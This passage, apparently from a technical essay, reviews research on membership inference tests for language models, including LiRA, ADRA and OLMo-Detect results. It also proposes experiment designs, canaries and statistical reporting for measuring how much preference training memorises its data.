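In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained over 4,000 models of between 10 million and one billion parameters on web text to test how well LiRA works at scale. After one pass over a dataset of the usual size for each model, the highest AUROC was 0.70, and the billion-parameter model scored 0.55. Adding reference models helped at first, but going from 128 to 256 raised the AUROC by only 0.2 per cent.

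Training for more epochs made members easier to detect on average. Over ten epochs, the AUROC for a 140-million-parameter model rose from 0.57 to 0.80. At very low false-positive rates, though, LiRA detected fewer members after later epochs than after earlier ones, so the higher AUROC did not mean that a tester could confidently identify more records.

For many records, LiRA had a roughly 50% chance of correctly identifying them as members, and retraining the model with the data in a different order could change the result.

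A high LiRA score also didn't mean anyone could extract the text. Of the 1,000 records with the highest scores, 713 were in the training data, compared with the 500 expected by chance. Extracting the easiest of those 713 would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90 per cent chance of success.

These results come from pretraining, where each text is one of millions. Preference training uses far fewer records and often repeats them, so LiRA may well do better there. A much simpler test already reached 0.93 on DPO models trained on Stack Exchange data. Reference models for preference training also take less compute to train, because they can all start from the same pretrained model.

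### How often a flagged record is really a member

Most studies test equal numbers of members and non-members. Gao and Yang, for instance, used 1,000 of each to test their protection for preference data. A real investigator might have a list of 10,000 suspected records, of which the developer used only 100. A test with a true-positive rate of 10 per cent and a false-positive rate of 1 per cent would flag 10 of the 100 members and 99 of the 9,900 non-members, so only about 9 per cent of the 109 flagged records would be members.

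If π is the share of candidates that are members, TPR the true-positive rate and FPR the false-positive rate, then:

share of flagged records that are members = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)

The table applies this to a test that finds 10 per cent of members.

| False-positive rate | Half of candidates are members | 10% are members | 1% are members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91% | 53% | 9% |
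| 0.1% | 99% | 92% | 50% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 91% |

The same reasoning applies to the LiRA score for the wedding record. If only 1 per cent of the candidates are members, a record whose score is 48 times as likely for a member as for a non-member still has only about a one-in-three chance of being a member.

AUROC doesn't depend on the proportion of members, π, so it doesn't show how likely a flagged example is to be a member. A study should report that probability at several plausible values of π, alongside the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate.

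A low false-positive rate is hard to achieve because the tester has to choose the threshold without knowing the tested model's training data. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026), Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues measured this on classifiers of images and shopping records. They set thresholds using only the reference models and aimed for a false-positive rate of 0.001 per cent. On an image classifier trained with standard measures against overfitting, the actual rate averaged 0.033 per cent and varied widely between models. On average, 91 per cent of flagged images were members when members made up 10 per cent of the candidates, and 67 per cent when they made up 1 per cent.

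LiRA also found fewer members when the model was better trained. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, it found 10.3 per cent of members when an image classifier was heavily overfitted, 2.7 per cent after measures against overfitting, and 0.5 per cent when the classifier also started from a pretrained model. Accuracy on new images rose from 93.6 to 94.1 and then to 97.0 per cent. Preference training also starts from a pretrained model, so a study that overtrains its models could report far more leakage than a developer would cause.

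A weak test underestimates leakage. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) examined five defences without formal guarantees and found that earlier evaluations had underestimated leakage by an order of magnitude. A study that compares training methods with a weak test may therefore rank one as more private only because the test misses more of its leakage.

### Training the model further to expose its data

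In *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction*, Yin, Morris and colleagues (2026) train the tested model further, unlike the tests above, and observe how easily it learns to reproduce a suspected text. The tester gives the model the beginning of the text, samples continuations and uses reinforcement learning to reward those that share wording with the real continuation. The tester then samples again. If the model had trained on the text before, its new continuations should be closer to the original than if it had not.

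This process could teach the model the text whether or not the text was a member. To limit this, Yin and colleagues developed ADRA, which compares each continuation with a pool containing the real ending and the endings of other candidate texts, and rewards it according to its best match. A second version, ADRA+, uses an older membership test to estimate how likely the text is to be a member, and gives more weight to the real ending when the estimate is high. Suppose a continuation scores 0.6 against the real ending and 0.3 against the best of the others. With an estimate of 0.8, the reward is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.54. With an estimate of 0.2, it is 0.36.

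Reinforcement learning suits the task of telling members from non-members because it adds little new information to the model. With SFT instead, the AUROC fell as training went on, probably because SFT taught the model both members and non-members.

The table gives AUROCs for SFT data. For the maths problems, the team fine-tuned Tulu 2 7B on the members. Aya and WildChat are parts of Tulu 3 8B's SFT data.

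| Data | ADRA+ | ADRA | Sampling without further training | Loss compared with the pretrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME problems | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Olympiad problems | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Aya | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| WildChat | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.66 |

ADRA's further training clearly improved on sampling alone. But it beat the simple comparison with the pretrained model by a wide margin only on AIME, where the members were problems from 2021 to 2024 and the non-members were from 2025, so differences between the years could account for part of that result. On the olympiad problems, which the team split at random into members and non-members, the two approaches were almost equal. When the tester had only a paraphrase of each olympiad problem, ADRA scored 0.69 and the comparison with the pretrained model scored 0.60.

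Another experiment resembles working out which of two answers a model trained on. The team trained a model on DeepSeek-R1's solutions to a set of questions and used Gemini's solutions to the same questions as the non-members. ADRA's AUROC was 0.98. However, because the members and non-members came from different models, the trained model could have favoured DeepSeek-R1's style without remembering any particular solution.

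Yin and colleagues didn't test their method on preference records, but a tester could apply it to the juice answer and the champagne answer separately and compare how quickly the model learned each. After DPO, the rejected answer might be unusually hard for the model to learn because training had lowered its probability, so slow learning could also be a sign that the record was in the training data.

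### One base model and one random split

Comparing the training stages of a finished model can't show which method memorises more. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) ran existing membership tests on data from every stage of OLMo 2. The more effective tests had average AUROCs of 0.59 and 0.62 on two sources of SFT data, 0.50 on DPO data, and 0.90 and 0.74 on two sets of maths problems from RLVR. Shi and colleagues attribute this pattern to the type of data, because maths problems from the mid-training stage were also easy to detect (0.88). So the scores aren't good evidence that DPO leaves no trace or that reinforcement learning leaves the most. Some of the RLVR problems came from the same collection as the mid-training problems, GSM8K, so the model may have seen them before reinforcement learning. The tests also scored one text at a time, so they couldn't detect a change in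 the gap between two answers.

In a matched experiment, researchers would start every method from the same model. They could first fine-tune it briefly on unrelated SFT examples, so that it can hold a conversation before it sees the test records. Newly written test records would be best, because a model can retain signs of pretraining data through later training. *Uncovering the Tells* (2026) found that a test for pretraining data worked as well or better after post-training on every model except OLMo 7B, where the AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.86 after SFT.

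The records need a random split, with all pairs that share a prompt, an answer or a user on the same side. A mismatch between members and non-members can change the results substantially. When Shi and colleagues replaced carefully matched members with randomly chosen ones, the AUROC of a loss-based test on web pages about maths rose by 0.29, while the AUROC of a test that corrects for compressed size fell by 0.31. They also trained a simple classifier to separate the matched members from non-members by their words alone. It scored between 0.48 and 0.52 on each type of data, so the words revealed almost nothing about membership. Every membership study should include this check, since it takes very little compute.

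With a pool of 20,000 records, for example, the experiment could have these arms:

- **SFT** trains on the prompts and chosen answers.
- **DPO** and **IPO** train on the full records.
- **RLHF** trains a reward model on the full records, then trains the policy on the same prompts. The limit on answer length must be high enough for the policy to reproduce the recorded answers.
- **Control** models go through each kind of training with other records from the same source and never see the pool.

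For each of the four methods, the researchers could train 16 models, each on a random half of the pool, so that each record is in the training data of about eight models. Each model could be tested in turn, with the other 15 as its LiRA reference models. With so few reference models, a single standard deviation estimated across all records is more reliable than a separate one for each record.

The control arm shows what result each test gives when the model has not memorised the pool. If a test separates the two halves of the pool in a model that saw neither, it has detected a difference between the texts rather than memorisation. If a control model reproduces a recorded answer, the answer was predictable. Unlike Google's control, these models were trained on similar records, so they can also rule out answers that a model could produce by generalising.

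Developers often use the same records for SFT and DPO, so an additional DPO arm could start from the SFT models. Comparing it with the main DPO arm would show how much of the memorisation in an ordinary DPO model comes from SFT.

#### Equal exposure and equal quality

Each method should pass over its records the same number of times, perhaps once in the main experiment and three times in a repeat. The researchers should count the updates that actually took place, as Yang and colleagues did when they treated a record as a member only if training had drawn it at least once. RLHF needs two counts, one for the reward model's passes over the records and one for the policy's attempts at each prompt. They should also save the policy's sampled answers and check how closely any of them match a recorded answer.

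Equal exposure doesn't make the models equally good. Researchers could save each model at regular intervals and have the same judge compare its answers to unseen prompts with those of the starting model. They could then measure memorisation in the saved model from each method that wins, say, 60 per cent of these comparisons.

Comparing DPO and SFT after the same number of passes over the data can give the opposite answer to comparing them at the same model quality. Suppose that after three passes DPO has an AUROC of 0.85 and SFT has 0.70, so DPO leaks more for the same exposure. If DPO reaches the final SFT model's quality after only half a pass, when its AUROC is 0.62, a developer who needs only that quality would leak less by using DPO and stopping early. Researchers should publish both comparisons, along with the learning rates and values of β, since a single setting could favour one method.

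### Canaries in each part of the record

A few hundred records could each carry one canary, which is a random code. The chance that a model guesses a random code is easy to calculate, but nobody knows exactly how likely it is to guess an ordinary answer.

- **In the prompt**, the person asking about the wedding might mention an eight-digit booking number.
- **In the chosen answer**, the chatbot might recommend a juice with an invented product code.
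- **In the rejected answer**, the champagne might have the code instead.
- **In the label**, a coin toss decides which of the two answers counts as preferred.

To test a planted code, the researchers rank its probability in the right context against those of 999 random codes they never used. If the model has learned nothing about it, the planted code will rank first about once in 1,000 tests. DPO might teach the model to write more or fewer product codes in general, but the ranking accounts for this because such a change would affect used and unused codes alike. For codes in rejected answers, the researchers should check both ends of the ranking, because an unusually low probability also indicates that the model was trained on the code.

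Some canaries should appear once and others four or sixteen times, because repetition had a strong effect on memorisation in SFT. Canary results should have their own column in any table, because a model may memorise canaries better than typical records.

### Choosing a test for each part

No single test covers the whole record, and each has its own typical false positive.

| What the model may have retained | Suitable test | Access needed | False positive to guard against |
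|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the prompt | Give the model the first half and measure the edit distance to the rest | Text output, with control over how the input begins | Public or predictable text that a control model also completes |
| Use of the prompt in reinforcement learning | Behavioural signals, such as unusually similar answers | Many sampled answers | Easy prompts that always get similar answers |
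| Wording of the chosen answer | Edit distance for copies, LiRA for weaker traces | Text output for copies; answer probabilities and reference models for LiRA | An answer that any good model would write, or one learned in an earlier SFT stage |
| Wording of the rejected answer | LiRA, counting both rises and falls in probability | Answer probabilities and reference models | A style that the model has learned to avoid in general |
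| Which answer won | Memorisation advantage, or accuracy on coin-toss labels | Probabilities of both answers, before and after training | A choice that a stranger could have guessed |
| Use of the whole record | LiRA on the gap between the two answers | Probabilities of both answers, and reference models | Non-members that share a prompt or an answer with a member |
| The comparison, in a reward model | LiRA on the difference between the two scores | Two scores, and reference reward models | A general preference, such as one for longer answers |
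| General content of the dataset | Embedding matches with sampled text | Many samples, and the dataset itself | Texts on the same subject that the model never saw |

A tester without reference models can fall back on PREMIA scores, preferably with a difference of logarithms.

### What a result of zero means

Google's RLHF model reproduced none of the 1,489 planted file paths. This doesn't show that the true rate is zero. If each path had a chance *p* of appearing, the probability of seeing none in *n* independent trials would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

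*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

If none of 1,489 trials leaks a secret, a paper should report "0 of 1,489, with a 95 per cent upper limit of 0.2 per cent". An RLHF model that leaked one secret in every thousand would still show no leaks in more than a fifth of such tests.

Even this limit assumes that the trials were independent. The 1,489 programs shared only 100 paths. If the program a path appears in doesn't affect whether the model memorises it, there were effectively only 100 trials, and the upper limit is about 3 per cent. Preference data has the same problem when one user supplies many records or one prompt appears in several pairs. Researchers can allow for this by keeping all the records from each user or prompt together when they resample the data to calculate a confidence interval.

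The limit also applies only to greedy decoding, the method Google used, not to repeated random sampling. If a tester sampled 1,489 outputs for one record without a match, the chance of a match per sample could still be 0.2 per cent. At that rate, an attacker who sampled 10,000 times would expect about 20 copies.

A test that flags none of 999 non-members may still have a false-positive rate of 0.3 per cent. At that rate, if the test finds 10 per cent of members and 1 per cent of candidates are members, only about a quarter of the records it flags would be members. To support a claim that the rate is no higher than 0.1 per cent, the test would have to flag none of about 3,000 non-members.

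Small samples also make an AUROC uncertain. For the smallest model, the DPO data in *OLMo-Detect* had 113 members and 113 non-members, so a single AUROC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.04. A measured value of 0.50 would be compatible with a true value of 0.57.

These calculations account for the choice of records but not for the randomness of training. If a method leaks nothing in three separate training runs, the same formula gives an upper limit of 63 per cent on the share of runs in which it would leak something.
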